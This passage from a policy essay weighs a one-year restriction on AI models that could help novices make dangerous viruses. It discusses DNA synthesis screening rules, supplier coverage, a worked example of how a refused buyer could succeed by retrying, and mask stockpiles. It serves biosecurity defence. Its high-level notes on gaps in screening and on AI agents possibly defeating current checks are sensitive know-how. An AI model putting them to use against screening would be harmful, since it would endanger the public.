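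An expiry date is harder to design, because a restriction that continues until the work is finished gives the people responsible little reason to finish, while one that lapses when they fall behind leaves the public unprotected. The law could set a fixed term of one year, with a single shorter renewal that the legislature can grant only after the agency publishes what is unfinished, who will do it and what it will cost. It could also end the restriction early if independent tests showed that anyone could download a model with the same ability, because withholding closed models would then achieve little. Stating these limits in advance would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who fear that temporary controls will keep growing and ask supporters to say where they would stop.

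### A year without AI help for biological weapons

Suppose a restriction delays by one year, to the end of 2027, the spread of models that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The danger is uncertain. In a trial with 153 novices, models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of laboratory tasks, though people who used them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that helped pay for the trial, and they expect later models to help more.

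The restriction would also do little about tools that are already public. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that two research groups rated 13 specialised biological AI tools as high-risk, and that eight of them are open-source. Only 3% of biological design tools had any safeguards in 2025. The one-year delay would therefore apply mainly to new general-purpose models.

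Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a natural use of that year, because it works whether or not an attacker uses AI. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Hendrycks and his co-authors all mention it with approval. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. These companies can check the sequence against known dangers and check who the customer is, then refuse or report the order.

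On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued a policy that replaces suppliers' own assurances with outside verification. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind private laboratories that take no federal money.

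Specific agencies are responsible for the work. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the standards agency NIST writes the standards and verifies the screening services, and the health department, with the agriculture department, keeps the list of approved suppliers. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports the bioengineer Drew Endy's concern that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

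IFP proposes two criteria for completion in 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic trials. It compares screening with hidden car trackers, which cut theft in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. But in IFP's own model of DNA orders, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers changes almost nothing, and protection improves quickly only above 50–60%.

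Refusing dangerous orders is not enough, because a refused buyer can try again. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and each of those catches 90% of the dangerous ones. A randomly chosen supplier would stop a dangerous order 72% of the time, but a buyer who could try three times without being reported would have a 63% chance of success. The new policy requires flagged orders to be reported to federal authorities, which should make repeated attempts much riskier.

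The policy conflicts with IFP's plan on one point, because the health department's list will be public. IFP warned against public lists and wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers screen. Federal buyers need to know which suppliers they may buy from, but officials could publish only the totals and let buyers check a supplier privately.

Preparation is easier to check for protective equipment, because inspectors can count unexpired masks and time a practice delivery. Congress provided $1 billion in 2026 for the US health department's national stockpile, which also has to cover drugs and vaccines. If factories need 90 days to meet demand, and a severe pandemic uses the 9.6 million masks a day that officials once expected, the stockpile needs about 860 million masks. At an assumed $1 each, they would take up most of its budget for a year.

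| Work | Status in late 2026 | Owner | Lead time | Test of completion | Done within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for federally funded buyers | Policy issued | NIST and health department | Until October 2027 | Suppliers pass surprise orders | Probably, if NIST has money |
| Screening for all US buyers | Bills in both chambers | Commerce Department, as proposed | A law, then up to a year for rules | Same, for every supplier | No |
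| New DNA-printing machines | Covered when federally funded buyers purchase them | Manufacturers and NIST | Until October 2027 | Machine refuses unscreened jobs | Partly |
| Machines already in laboratories | Voluntary trade-ins | Nobody | Unknown | Same | No |
| 80% of suppliers worldwide | Mostly voluntary | Several governments | Target of 2030 | Share that screen and pass | No |
| Reserve of masks | Part of national stockpile | Health department | Months, if factories have capacity | Usable masks, timed delivery | Yes, with money |

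The second row shows the problem with starting late. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that gives the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for every supplier. Even if Congress acted in March, the rules might not arrive until March 2028, three months after the restriction ended. To use the year fully, a government would need to pass the law before the restriction began or write a shorter deadline into it.

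Getting foreign suppliers to screen orders will take longer. The United States has about 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, China 33% and the European Union 11%. Full compliance in all three would reach 69%, so the 80% target also depends on companies elsewhere. Some foreign suppliers may start screening even if their own countries don't require it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad, and IFP reports that a German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

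Few people are available to do the work. IFP counted fewer than 50 full-time workers in the field worldwide and wants five times as many. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, know of nobody who works full-time on securing the machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. They also report that screening long sequences is no longer enough, because laboratories have become better at assembling genes from short pieces. They add that AI agents may defeat many current checks unless developers patch them. A supplier that passes a test may therefore fail a harder one within a year.

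By the end of 2027, a well-funded government could have the federal policy working, the largest suppliers tested and the masks bought. The policy was already due by October, so a new emergency programme would deserve no credit for it, but the restriction would deserve credit for the policy being in place before the danger arrived. The programme would share the credit for the masks if nobody had otherwise planned to buy them. Masks would also help in a natural pandemic, as would the vaccine research and hospital preparations that the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall wants alongside screening.

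*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats private supply chains as part of biological resilience. For masks, those supply chains may matter more than the size of the first purchase. N95s bought in 2027 would expire around 2032. Replacing a fifth of the reserve each year would take about 170 million masks, and annual orders that size would also give factories a reason to keep production lines open.
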